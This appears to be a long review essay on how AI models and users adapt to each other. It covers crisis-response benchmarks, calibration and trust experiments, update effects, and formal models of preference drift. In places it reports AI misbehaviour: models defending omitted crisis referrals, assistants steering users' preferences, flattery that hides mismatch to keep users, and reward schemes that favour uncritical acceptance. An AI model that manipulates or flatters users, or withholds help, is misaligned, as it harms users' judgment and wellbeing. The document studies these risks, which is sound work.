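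For each conversation, a clinician approved a list of about ten things, on average, that the final reply should do and gave each a weight from 1 to 20. A language model had drafted most of the lists, but clinicians reworded 88.5 percent of the drafted items and added 1,731 of their own. Three language models decided by majority vote which items each reply met, and the reply's score was those items' share of the total weight. If a reply met items weighted 20 and 10 but missed one weighted 10, it scored 75 percent. On a sample of 75 conversations, the models agreed with individual clinicians slightly more (a kappa of 0.73) than the clinicians agreed with one another (0.64).

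The best model, Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4 percent and the median model 71.4 percent. Clinicians' model answers scored 98.7 percent, though they had written them with the list in view. Scores varied widely between kinds of behaviour:

| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralizing | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
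| Recognize the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Point to specific help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Calm the situation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Include safety disclaimers | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The last row matters least because the drafting instructions required a disclaimer item on every list, even when the case didn't call for one. The rows for help and calming support the headline finding better. Of the replies that fully recognized the crisis, 35.3 percent omitted at least one step toward help that the clinician had specified. The rate was 15.9 percent for the strongest model and 69.6 percent for the weakest.

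Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the cases where a model missed a step and found that 94.5 percent still offered some route to a person, and 77 percent named a crisis line or emergency service. The other 5.5 percent offered nothing at any point. If the sample is typical, models offered no route to help in about 2 percent of the conversations where they recognized the crisis (0.055 × 0.353). "Frequently fail to refer" is therefore too strong if it means giving no referral at all. More often, the referral was vague or incomplete, or the model had made it earlier and left it out of the final reply.

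Sentio's *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk*, a smaller test of one open-source model, had a similar result. The model nearly always showed empathy and encouraged users to reach out to someone, but it named a specific resource in only 41 percent of replies.

Rein and colleagues also tested whether models could tell what their replies were missing. They showed 22 of the models their own reply next to one that met an item they had missed, and asked which was better to send. The models usually preferred their own, though they could identify the reply that met the item once they were told what the item was. In 39 percent of their explanations about missing resources, they argued that leaving the resources out had been right. The study does not settle whether the models or the clinicians had better judgement. A reply's score was also only weakly linked to clinicians'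 overall opinion of it.

The scoring favours long replies, because a longer reply has more chances to meet an item. Muse Spark 1.2 had a median length of 747 words, compared with 320 for the models as a group, and fell from first to seventh place after a simple correction for length. Naming a helpline or building a safety plan takes space, but a person in crisis may also be overloaded. Because the users were scripted, the results don't show whether a real person would read 747 words.

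Safety filters can also fail by leaving the user without a reply. One model's service returned no reply in 34.2 percent of conversations where the user became increasingly agitated, but in only 0.8 percent of those about planning suicide. A test that only counted refusals would have scored each missing reply as a success.

### False alarms and missed crises

Because crises are rare, any system that acts on distress can raise far more false alarms than correct ones, even if its detector is fairly accurate. Suppose 100 of 100,000 users are in crisis, and the detector has 90 percent sensitivity (it flags 90 percent of people in crisis) and 95 percent specificity (it does not flag 95 percent of everyone else). It flags 90 of the 100 people in crisis, but also 5 percent of the other 99,900, which is 4,995 false alarms. Only 1.8 percent of the 5,085 people it flags are in crisis.

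The detector makes thousands of mistakes even with a small error rate because so many users are not in crisis. For half of its flags to be right without missing more people, its specificity would have to rise to about 99.91 percent. OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote to its 2025 post, where it compares the task to testing for a rare disease and accepts some false alarms to find enough of the dangerous conversations.

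Waiting for a second sign, as in a POMDP, reduces false alarms. If the same detector checked a later conversation from each flagged user and its errors were independent, it would flag 81 of the 90 people in crisis again, but only about 250 of the 4,995 others. Nearly one in four of these second flags would be correct. However, waiting would miss nine more people in crisis and delay the response to everyone else. The gain would also be smaller in practice because errors repeat. For example, Anthropic's classifier deliberately flags fiction about suicide, so a novelist writing on that subject could trigger it every day.

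How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what follows a flag. By Horvitz's threshold, acting on the first flag is worthwhile if the benefit to a person in crisis is more than about 55 times the harm to a person flagged by mistake (4,995 / 90). That benefit is the harm of a crisis multiplied by the chance that the action prevents it. Suppose the harm of a crisis is a million times worse than seeing a needless helpline banner. The banner is then worth showing even if it helps only one in 10,000 people in crisis, because the benefit is still 100 times the annoyance. If telling a relative by mistake is 500 times worse than showing a needless banner, the notification would have to prevent the harm for about one in 36 people in crisis. This supports showing helplines freely but having people review a case before anybody contacts a relative.

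A needless referral still does some harm. A user who wanted to talk about a bad week may take a helpline number as a brush-off and say less next time, and one who sees the banner every day may ignore it on the day she needs it. Common Sense Media, which tested Claude as a source of support for teenagers, found that it gave crisis resources when users signalled self-harm but often misjudged when to inform, listen or refer. An assistant can reduce the harm by continuing the conversation after it gives the number, as OpenAI's sample reply does.

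A person can die if a crisis is missed, but detecting one does not guarantee that the person gets help. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025 after months of confiding in ChatGPT. According to NPR, her parents, closest friend and therapist did not know how serious her condition was. ChatGPT recommended the 988 crisis line, but it is unclear whether she ever contacted it. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs to be connected with a person trained to assess the risk and arrange care.

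Trusted Contact, which OpenAI introduced in 2026, brings in another person, who may not be trained. It also works only for users who have already chosen someone, and people who hide their distress from everyone close to them may be the least likely to do that.

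## How users adjust to an assistant's signals

While an assistant adapts to its users, they also learn to interpret its signals, such as its stated confidence, and what they learn may be wrong.

### Learning what stated confidence is worth

*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether people can learn to correct for an AI whose stated confidence is misleading. Each of the 200 online participants completed 50 trials. In each trial, they watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw which colour the AI had picked as the most numerous and how confident it was. They judged whether the AI was right, got immediate feedback, and earned a cent if they were correct. Every colour had the same number of dots, so participants could do well only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

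The AI was right half the time, and its confidence followed one of four patterns. The table shows the AI's typical confidence in each pattern and how often participants judged the AI correctly.

| Stated confidence | When right | When wrong | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
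| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

Accuracy improved in all four groups. At first, people believed 62 percent of the overconfident AI's wrong answers, but only 19 percent by the end.

The confidence scores were unusually informative. Someone who knew how Li and Steyvers had generated them could have correctly judged whether an answer was right 97 percent of the time. Even the standard AI was not strictly calibrated, since nearly all the answers it gave with 70 percent confidence were right. A real assistant's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones much less reliably, so learning to read it should take longer.

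### A model of the learning

Li and Steyvers fitted a model that works in log-odds: the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Log-odds are 0 at 50 percent and about 2.2 at 90 percent. If c is the AI's stated confidence and v is how likely the user thinks it is to be right, then:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is the user's baseline trust and w is how strongly she responds to stated confidence. A user who takes the AI at its word has b = 0 and w = 1. If w is negative, higher stated confidence makes her more doubtful. On average, participants started at about b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, so when the AI claimed 50 percent confidence, they thought it had about a 65 percent chance of being right.

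After each trial, the user compares the outcome g (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) with her expectation v, and adjusts both numbers:

b ← b + α_b (g − v)

w ← w + α_w (g − v) × log(c / (1 − c))

This is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which began as a theory of Pavlovian conditioning. The learning rates α_b and α_w set how far one surprise moves each number, and they can differ for right and wrong answers.

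Suppose the overconfident AI claims 90 percent confidence and is wrong. A typical participant expected it to be right with probability 0.89, so the surprise is −0.89. The fitted learning rates after a wrong answer were 0.46 for b and 0.05 for w, so b falls to 0.19 and w to 0.59. The next time the AI claims 90 percent confidence, the participant expects it to be right with probability 0.82.

Over 50 trials, baseline trust in the overconfident AI fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while trust in the underconfident one rose from 0.57 to 2.5. The model matched 75 percent of participants' decisions.

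People found reversed confidence much harder to learn. In that group, 44 percent were still at or below 60 percent accuracy over the last 20 trials, compared with less than 15 percent in the other groups. Those who learned the pattern ended with w, the weight they gave to confidence, at −2.15, so they treated high confidence as a warning. The others ended at 0.01, meaning they had stopped responding to confidence but had not learned to reverse it. After wrong answers, the learning rate for w was about 30 times higher in those who learned the pattern (0.50 against 0.015). This doesn't explain why only some people learned, because the rates were estimated from the same decisions that distinguish the two groups.

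### Learning without an answer key

People can therefore partly correct for a miscalibrated AI, at least when higher confidence still means a better chance of being right. Li and Steyvers suggest that designers might then tolerate some miscalibration if fixing it would reduce accuracy or fairness. But each new user would have to learn the correction for herself and would accept many wrong answers while learning it.

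She would also need to find out which answers were wrong. Li and Steyvers note that learning would probably be harder if feedback came late or not at all, as is usual in everyday chat. Users could get feedback by checking answers themselves, but they seem to check less when they most need to. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* found that users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts in conversations where Claude produced a finished piece of work, such as a document or program. In Anthropic's *How people check Claude's work*, a survey of 129 people, the biggest barrier to checking was a lack of expertise in the subject. Respondents also developed new checking habits after catching errors too late.

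Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that people who had used Claude longer were more likely to get successful responses. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, the advantage was about 4 percentage points after controls for task type and other factors. However, Claude itself judged which conversations had succeeded, and people who got poor results may have stopped using it, which would make the remaining users look more skilled. Even if the whole gain is real, it may come from asking better questions rather than from knowing which answers to doubt.

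Feedback does not always change how accurate people say they expect an AI to be. *The Belief Update Gate* reanalysed data from 240 people who made ten decisions with an AI in each of three tasks. After each decision, they learned whether the AI had been right and rated how likely it was to be right in future, from 0 to 100. In 67.3 percent of cases, the rating did not change. Changes were most common in the first three decisions of a task, and more likely when the outcome was surprising. When people did change their ratings, the average change was about the size that Bayesian updating would produce.

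Some participants may have left their rating unchanged because their opinion shifted only slightly, or because they were tired of using the slider. Still, the ratings of people who never moved the slider ended about 30 points away from the AI's actual accuracy, compared with 21 points for everyone else. Li and Steyvers may have found faster learning partly because their participants only had to judge the AI.

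### Marking the doubtful parts of an answer

A long answer may contain one doubtful claim among several solid ones, and a single confidence score doesn't show which claim is doubtful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared three ways of marking uncertainty. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers that GPT-4o-mini had written in advance. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, and a third saw the less certain words shaded red. A fourth group saw no marking. Everyone could open the links in the answer or search the web.

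People shown word-level shading, the finest kind of marking, agreed with the AI on 73 percent of questions, compared with 67 percent for people shown no marking. The other two kinds of marking did not change agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word-level marking reassures users about the rest of the text. The shading is also easy to misread because it reflects how likely the model was to choose each word, not how likely the claim is to be true.

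The step-by-step diagram reduced checking. People who saw it opened links on about 32 percent of questions, compared with 56 percent for people who saw no marking, and searched the web on 25 percent, compared with 34 percent. Villavicencio and colleagues worry that people used the diagram as a substitute for outside evidence. The drop in web searches is less concerning, because most of the skipped searches were for right answers. When the AI was wrong, the diagram group searched about as often as the unmarked group, on roughly a third of questions, but opened fewer links.

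None of the displays made people's final answers more accurate. The scores were often overconfident, and some participants who checked carefully still couldn't tell who was right. The three displays also differed in format (a bar, a diagram and coloured text) and in how they estimated uncertainty, so the diagram's effect may come from its layout rather than its level of detail.

### Children checking an AI partner

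The way an assistant talks may also affect whether people check what it says. *Do You Trust It... or Check It?* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a biology game for children aged 8 to 10. Each child read a knowledge card and made a first judgement, then received a partly wrong suggestion from an AI agent. The child could accept the suggestion, question it or look for evidence. One version of the agent talked like a friendly partner and another like a plain tool. A third switched between the two, becoming more like a tool when a running estimate of the child's trust suggested the child was relying on it too much.

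Twelve children took part, and 11 sessions were usable. One child accepted the wrong suggestion, five questioned it, three looked for evidence and two made no choice. All four children with the partner-like agent questioned the suggestion. With the tool-like agent, two looked for evidence and one questioned it.

The numbers are far too small to show that a friendly manner encourages children to disagree. The game also offered "question" and "seek evidence" as choices, so it doesn't show whether children would think of checking unprompted. Still, of the five who questioned the agent, three identified the mistake in its explanation, one pointed to evidence in the game and one simply disagreed. The children had just read about the subject, which gave them knowledge that many adults in Anthropic's survey lacked.

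### Correcting what users expect

Designers can also tell users directly what a system can do. In *SPEAR* (2026), Long and Chilton propose five principles for AI agents that act on a user's behalf, and illustrate them with an agent that books flights:

- Specification: the user and the agent agree on the goal. The agent asks what "affordable and convenient" means before it books.
- Process: the agent knows when to act and when to ask. It does not switch to the user's personal card because the company account has expired.
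- Evaluation: the user can judge the result. The agent reports that the flight arrives 30 minutes after her deadline, as well as confirming the booking.
- Adaptation: the agent learns from past use, but the user can revise what it has learned.
- Recalibration: the user adjusts her trust, expectations and habits to what the agent can actually do.

Under the last principle, not every adjustment by the user counts as an improvement. Suppose she tells the agent that a more distant airport is fine if it saves at least $100. After several good bookings, she assumes the agent will remember this, although it cannot reliably keep preferences. She has adapted to the agent, but she is now wrong about what it can do. Long and Chilton suggest that the agent tell her the preference applies only to this booking and "has not been saved for future trips".

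*SPEAR* is a position paper, so it does not test whether such messages work. Their clear advantage over learning from experience is that users can find out about a limit before it causes a problem, such as a missed flight. But this works only for limits the developer knows about. A system can reliably report that it has not saved a preference, but it often cannot detect when its answer is wrong.

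### A moving target

Anything a user learns about an assistant can go out of date when the assistant changes. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, describe users who still expect the assistant to behave like an earlier version, and so no longer know when to rely on it.

In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, Liu (2026) reanalysed a chess experiment with 100 people that shows how much people's decisions can suffer when an AI's advice suddenly gets worse. For some participants, the advice fell from 80 percent correct to 20 percent after the twentieth of 30 trials. Their share of good final moves dropped from 70 percent to 21 percent in the next five trials, then recovered to only 33 percent in the last five. The moves they chose before seeing the advice did not get noticeably worse, so the advice caused the drop. Ten trials are too few to show whether they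 would eventually have recovered, and a real update would rarely make an assistant's advice that much worse.

An update can leave users with more wrong answers even if it makes the assistant more accurate. Suppose a shopkeeper's assistant gets 80 of 100 questions right, and all 20 errors are about sales tax. She learns to check its tax answers and corrects every error, so she ends up with 100 right answers. A new version gets 90 right, but its ten errors are about other subjects. She still checks only the tax answers, so she ends up with 90. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) argues that developers should weigh a new model's accuracy against its compatibility with what users have already learned.

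Users noticed such a loss in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 protest posts on X. Some of the people posting had learned GPT-4o's quirks and built their work around them, and felt the change had wiped out that effort. OpenAI restored the model as an option within days. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show what the most vocal users lost but not how many others adjusted without trouble.

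Other users may not notice that an update has made an assistant worse. In an experiment reported in *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people corrected a simple game-playing agent, which then changed in response. They compared the old and new versions and chose which to keep. When the change had made the agent worse overall, only 42 percent of those who saw both versions on the original game board chose correctly, even though the researchers had warned them that updates could do harm. Among people who saw the board where the two versions' scores differed most, 72.7 percent chose correctly. Finding that board required a score for every outcome, which developers of chat assistants often lack.

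If an assistant announced every change, users would soon stop reading the notices. Ferrario and Hatherley propose telling users only about changes large enough to affect how they should rely on the system. That is manageable for occasional updates, but an assistant that adapts to its user's state may change its behaviour several times in one conversation.

Such changes can also make an assistant's signals harder to interpret. If the assistant argues against its own advice whenever the shopkeeper seems too trusting, she may think it is unsure of that advice, even though the advice may be as sound as any other it gives.

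The speed at which an AI adapts also affects how an interaction settles. In *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (2024), 30 people played a game against an AI that adjusted its moves at five speeds. When it adapted slowly, play tended to settle near a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own move. When it adapted faster, play shifted towards a Stackelberg equilibrium, where one side chooses its move knowing how the other will respond.

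## Mathematical models of mutual adaptation

The person and the AI in that game adjusted only their moves. In a conversation, each side also has to learn what the other's messages mean, and what the user wants may change over months. In *Co-Alignment*, Li and Song (2025) modelled how two partners learn to communicate. Their framework, Bidirectional Cognitive Alignment (BiCA), trains an AI together with a simulated human so that each adapts to the other. Other researchers have since modelled how an assistant might change what its users want.

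### The parts of BiCA

BiCA's main test is a navigation task on a grid of 8 by 8 squares with random obstacles. The AI has to reach a goal but sees only a 3-by-3 area. The simulated human sees the whole map, and the two exchange short messages, such as a direction or a number. BiCA has five parts:

- The AI policy is a neural network that takes in what the AI sees, the human's latest message and a memory of earlier steps. It gives a probability for each move.
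- The simulated human is a similar network with a table of which messages to send in which situations. It revises the table as it learns.
- The message generator chooses a code for the AI's next message, based on the task, the AI's uncertainty, its recent failures and whether its rewards are rising. The pair has to work out during training what the codes mean.
- The mapper translates the simulated human's internal state, a list of numbers, into the form that the AI uses, so that a program can compare the two.
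- The instructor decides when to give the simulated human a hint.

Training adjusts all five parts to reduce a single quantity, the loss:

L = L_task + λ_A [D_A − τ_A]₊ + λ_H [D_H − τ_H]₊ + β L_IB + μ L_rep + κ L_teach

L_task falls as the pair earns more reward. D_A and D_H measure how far the AI and the human have drifted from their starting behaviour. The brackets [ ]₊ turn negative values into zero, so drift is penalised only when it exceeds the AI's limit, τ_A, or the human's limit, τ_H. L_IB keeps the code simple by rising when messages carry more information. L_rep rises when the two internal states differ, and L_teach rises with each hint. The other Greek letters are weights.

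The formula for L_rep is flawed as printed because one of its two terms compares the human's internal states with translations of those same states instead of with the AI's states. A mapper that changed nothing would score perfectly on that term.

### Limiting how far each side drifts

BiCA measures drift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the new probability p of each action with its starting probability p₀:

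D = Σ p × ln(p / p₀)

Suppose the simulated human starts out choosing between two messages equally often, and after training it chooses them 90 and 10 percent of the time. The drift is:

0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368

Drift is measured in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. With a budget of 0.2 nats, this drift is 0.168 over, so the loss rises by 0.168 × λ_H. A move to 80/20 produces a drift of only 0.193, which is within budget and adds nothing to the loss. After each round of training, λ_H rises if the drift was over budget and falls if it was under, so the same excess is penalized more heavily the longer the drift stays over budget.

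The budget limits the size of a change but not its direction. A shopkeeper who goes from checking 50 percent of the assistant's answers to checking 90 percent uses as much of the budget as one who goes from 50 percent to 10 percent.

The training procedure also applies the penalty for human drift to the wrong party. It uses the penalty only when updating the simulated human, while the AI's update penalizes only the AI's own drift. This can keep a simulated human close to its starting behaviour, but a developer cannot update a real user. To protect real users, the AI's own training would need a penalty for changing them.

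### What the navigation results show

The pair earned 50 points for reaching the goal and lost 1 for each step, 5 for each collision and 0.05 for each message symbol. With BiCA, they reached the goal within the 80-step limit in 85.5 percent of runs, compared with 70.3 percent for a baseline in which only the AI adapted. Runs averaged 53.8 steps with BiCA and 59.7 with the baseline. If every failed run lasted the full 80 steps, successful runs averaged about 49 steps with BiCA and 51 with the baseline, so BiCA mainly raised the success rate and shortened successful runs only slightly.

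Li and Song report much larger gains on measures of adaptation itself. For example, the "230% better" mutual adaptation they report is 89.6 percent compared with 27.2 percent.

| Measure | BiCA | Baseline | What the baseline lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual adaptation | 89.6% | 27.2% | A human that adapts |
| Convergence on a shared code | 84.3% | 19.5% | Message learning |
| Match between internal states | 76.4% | 30.1% | The mapper |
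| Teaching effectiveness | 91.2% | 45.3% | The instructor |

The last column explains most of these gaps. A pair in which the human cannot adapt will do badly on mutual adaptation, so the table mainly confirms that the baseline had these parts switched off.

The success rate is a fairer measure, because both systems could reach the goal. But the baseline differed from BiCA in four ways, and the gain of 15 percentage points might come from the instructor's hints alone. A baseline identical to BiCA except that the human never learns would have isolated the effect of mutual adaptation.

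Li and Song also claim that BiCA was 23 percent more robust in unfamiliar conditions. Their simulated human normally garbles 5 percent of its message symbols, and they programmed that rate to rise to 10 percent in unfamiliar conditions when no instructor guides it. The baseline had no instructor, so its human's error rate doubled, which builds part of BiCA's advantage into the simulation. The paper has no table for the 23 percent figure or for its claim that learned messages beat handcrafted ones by 84 percent.

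The follow-up tests add to the doubts. Li and Song tested 15 variants of BiCA to see which parts mattered, and each reached the goal in only 3 to 16 percent of runs. It is strange that they all did so much worse than the main system, since they included both larger and smaller message codes and both looser and tighter drift budgets. The variants may have had less training, but the paper does not explain the gap. The success rates are also all multiples of 1/32, although the appendix describes 500 runs per variant. If each variant had 32 runs, the improvement Li and Song report for loose budgets over tight ones was five successes instead of two.

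In a second task, the AI suggested regions to explore on a two-dimensional map of simple shapes, and a simulated user picked points, which a hidden formula then scored. Over ten sessions of 100 interactions, the AI's and the user's internal states correlated at 0.68. The experiment had no baseline, so the result does not show that adapting to each other helped.

Li and Song acknowledge that they used a very simple world, short runs and no real participants, and that long-term effects remain unexplored. Moghaddam and Alipour suggest that a better test would need to keep the same partners over repeated sessions and compare each session's results with those of the person or the AI alone, whichever did better.

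### Partners that have not trained together

Partners that train together may develop habits that nobody else shares. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a cooking game in which two players have to prepare one of three dishes without talking. AI agents succeeded every time with their training partners but only 18.75 percent of the time with partners from other training runs. Some pairs failed even though both agents had settled on the same recipe.

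Li and Song report no test of BiCA with a partner it had never trained with, and every real user would be such a partner. Its performance might drop less with new partners, since some of its messages are ordinary directions.

Biswas and colleagues avoid private habits by training in levels. Simple agents at the lowest level each follow a fixed recipe. Agents at the next level learn to adapt to these and then stop learning. The final AI trains with this second group, whose members respond to what it does but can no longer develop private habits with it. It succeeded 82 percent of the time with unfamiliar adaptive agents. With 25 people, it completed the dish in 79.6 percent of episodes, compared with 52.0 percent for the strongest rival method.

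This AI adapted to its partners largely by leading them. The partners had learned to wait and see, so it committed to a recipe first in about 80 percent of episodes with simulated partners. When it did, the partner followed 84 percent of the time. Following does no harm in the cooking game, because any finished dish counts as a success, but it can when an assistant leads people towards goals they would not otherwise have chosen.

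### Preferences as part of the system

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, model this influence by treating preferences as changing during the interaction. They divide them into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and values. The exhausted shopkeeper may want a one-line answer tonight, need correct prices by morning, see herself as someone who does her own accounts, and value her independence. An assistant that satisfies only the short-term want may work against the other three.

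At each step t, the model describes the state of the world x_t, the person's layered preferences θ_t and her beliefs b_t. The AI chooses an action a_t. Designers choose the interaction structure m_t, which covers things like how the AI frames options. The update rule is:

(x_{t+1}, θ_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) ~ P( · | x_t, θ_t, b_t, a_t, m_t)

The user's next situation, preferences and beliefs depend partly on chance and partly on her current ones, what the AI does and how it presents its actions. As in the models of mental load, the AI cannot observe her state directly and has to infer it. Unlike in those models, the AI can also change her goals.

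The AI tries to improve its estimate of her well-being over the whole period, within five constraints:

- Inner coherence: it should not cause lasting conflict between the layers of her preferences.
- Reflective endorsement: at the end of the period, she should approve of how things went.
- Bounded influence: it should not shift her preferences too far or too fast.
- Epistemic integrity: factual errors that affect her preferences should not grow.
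- Empowerment: the less sure it is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Bounded influence is the counterpart of BiCA's drift budget, but it applies to the AI's policy, so it restrains the right party. It also has a different reference point. BiCA counts any departure from the human's starting behaviour, while Kanwal and Tran compare a person's expected preferences under the AI's policy π with those she would have developed under a baseline policy π₀:

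Δ_t = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

Here d measures distance. The sum of all Δ_t must stay within a budget B, and each Δ_t must stay below δ_max.

Suppose θ is the share of answers for which the shopkeeper wants an explanation. Over three months, θ would fall from 0.60 to 0.58 and then 0.56 with a baseline assistant, but it falls from 0.55 to 0.45 and then 0.35 with an adaptive one. The monthly gaps between the two are 0.05, 0.13 and 0.21, for a total of 0.39. If δ_max is 0.25 and B is 0.30, each monthly gap is below δ_max, but the total exceeds B.

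These formulas do not quite do what Kanwal and Tran intend. A lasting change counts again at every step, so a constant gap of 0.05 would use up the budget in six months, even if the shopkeeper welcomed the change. The limit δ_max is meant to control the speed of change, but it caps the size of the gap, so it would allow a jump of 0.2 in a single month.

Reflective endorsement also has a loophole. The shopkeeper judges the period by the preferences she has at the end of it, which the assistant may have shaped. An assistant that gradually taught her not to care about explanations could pass this test, unless doing so exceeded the influence budget.

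Kanwal and Tran offer a sketch and report no experiment. The sketch's main result is a precise list of the choices still to be made, including the distance measure, the budgets and the baseline.

### The trust trap

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, have a model that produces numbers. The three researchers, from Google DeepMind, simulated 1,000 people who each have a personal assistant. Each person's values are a list of numbers V, and the assistant's picture of those values is M. A third list, E, stands for the values that would serve the person best in current conditions. Leaving out the influence of friends and small random changes, the update rules are:

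M(t+1) = (1 − λ) M(t) + λ V(t)

V(t+1) = V(t) + α (M(t) − V(t)) + w (E(t) − V(t))

The assistant updates its picture of the person at rate λ. The person learns from experience at rate w, while the assistant pulls them towards its picture of them with strength α. The paper calls α "alignment strength", but α measures the assistant's influence on the person.

Suppose the shopkeeper has always cared most about serving people at the counter, but her customers now prefer to order online. This experience tends to make her care more about deliveries, but her assistant, which learned her values from years of conversations, keeps suggesting plans that focus on counter service.

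When conditions change at a steady speed v, she ends up behind them by a constant distance:

lag = (v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

With the paper's default rates (α and λ at 0.1, w at 0.05), the assistant's influence doubles the lag from 20 times v to 40 times v. The gap between the shopkeeper and the assistant's picture of her is only v / λ, or 10 times v, however strong the influence is.

That small gap matters because it determines how much she uses the assistant:

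P(use) = exp(−γ × ‖V − M‖²)

Here ‖V − M‖ is the distance between her values and the assistant's estimate of them, and γ, set to 5, is how sensitive she is to a mismatch. So her trust depends on how closely that estimate matches her values, not on whether she or the assistant has kept up with changes in the world. Tomašev and colleagues call this the trust trap.

The trap is easiest to see after a sudden change. The table applies the two rules above to one user at the default rates when E shifts by 1.5 units, the same shift used in one of the paper's simulations.

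| Assistant's influence α | Steps until she has closed half the gap | Lowest probability of use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 47% |
| 0.1 | 25 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 94% |

In the model, a user the assistant does not influence moves away from its outdated picture of her, finds that the picture no longer fits and uses the assistant less. If the assistant influences her strongly, she stays close to the old picture and has little reason to stop using the assistant. Flattery makes this worse by hiding part of the mismatch. When the distance between her and the picture is 0.5, the probability that she uses the assistant is 29 percent if she sees the whole mismatch and 88 percent if flattery hides nine-tenths of its effect.

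Tomašev and colleagues prove that people in the model always recover once conditions stop changing, so "trap" overstates the result in one respect, even though the strongly influenced population seemed stuck in a simulation of 150 steps. If conditions keep changing, people may not recover, and their lag can slow society as a whole. If institutions follow people's values as fast as people learn from experience, assistants with the default settings reduce the pace of change from a half to a third of what outside forces alone would produce.

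The paper's main theorem is that under steady change, the total error grows with α, so the best fixed level of influence is almost none. This follows largely from the assumption that the assistant only pulls people towards their past values and never tells them anything new about the world. A real assistant could tell the shopkeeper that her customers have moved online, and she might then adjust sooner than she would have alone.

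Updating the assistant's picture faster also helps. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 reduces the steady lag from 40 times v to 24 times v. Tomašev and colleagues also propose reducing the assistant's influence whenever V is far from E, and restoring it once the person has caught up. This works in their simulation, where the program has access to E. A real assistant would have to estimate which values suit the person's circumstances, and they accept that it could do so only from indirect signs.

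### Who decides which changes are acceptable

In BiCA, the developer sets a numerical limit on human change. Li and Song say that how far AI should influence human thinking needs "broader consideration" than a technical bound, but they do not say who should consider it.

In the social-norms model, moving towards E always counts as an improvement. Tomašev and colleagues admit that this can be wrong. If society were abandoning human rights protections, an assistant that held people to their old values would help them, and the proposed remedy would weaken its influence just when it was useful. They think people should stay free to choose how their views develop.

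Tomašev and colleagues also examine what happens when developers supply their own values, for example by training a model on written principles. In this version, the assistant's picture of each user is drawn partly towards a fixed point C. Suppose that two groups' circumstances favour values of +1 and −1, and that C is 0. If the developer's pull on the assistant is as strong as the user's, the groups end up at +0.5 and −0.5 under the model's default rates, even if they never meet. The researchers leave the long-term effects of such central values open, and suggest that principles which vary with context might preserve more diversity.

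Kanwal and Tran want developers to state the limits openly, but do not choose the limits themselves. The baseline, for instance, might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. They concede that a baseline of no intervention fails when someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination, because leaving those preferences alone may do more harm than changing them. They also reject a cautious rule from earlier work by Carroll and colleagues, under which a policy is acceptable only if it is at least as good as inaction by the standards of every preference the person might have. They argue that following this rule would often mean doing nothing. Of the three models, only theirs formally includes the person's own judgment, through reflective endorsement.

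Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026), in *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, propose an agent that deliberately influences how people perceive it. If it detected a drop in trust, for example, it might work more slowly for a while to repair the relationship. They warn that this mutual adaptation could also reinforce undesired behaviour. Their proposal relies on a "shared, implicit social contract" that people and agents would have to identify and follow, but users cannot easily object to terms that are not written down.

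The shopkeeper's new preference for one-line answers would be judged differently under each model. The change would be acceptable under BiCA if it was small enough, and under the social-norms model if short answers suited her present circumstances. Under Constructive Alignment, the judgment would depend on how she would have changed with another assistant and whether she approves of the result.

Moghaddam and Alipour want developers to test every update to an adaptive system before activating it, and to be able to reverse it afterwards. Reversing an update would restore the shopkeeper's old assistant, but not her habit of reading explanations.

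## Flattery, manipulation and dependence

How an assistant uses an estimate of a user's state depends on what the developer rewards, and the same estimate can serve opposite aims.

In a hypothetical task with two options, the user and the AI disagree on some questions, and the AI is right on 70 percent of these questions. When they disagree, one user accepts 90 percent of the AI's right advice and 40 percent of its wrong advice, while another accepts all of it.

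| | Selective user | User who accepts everything |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts right advice | 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% | 70% |
| Accepts wrong advice | 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% | 30% |
| Total acceptance | 75% | 100% |
| Rejects wrong advice | 0.3 × 0.6 = 18% | 0% |
| Final accuracy | 63 + 18 = 81% | 70% |

A system that earns its reward from accepted advice does best with the second user, although she is right less often. If q is the AI's accuracy on these questions, and a_R and a_W are again the accepted shares of right and wrong advice, then:

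acceptance = q a_R + (1 − q) a_W

accuracy = q a_R + (1 − q)(1 − a_W)

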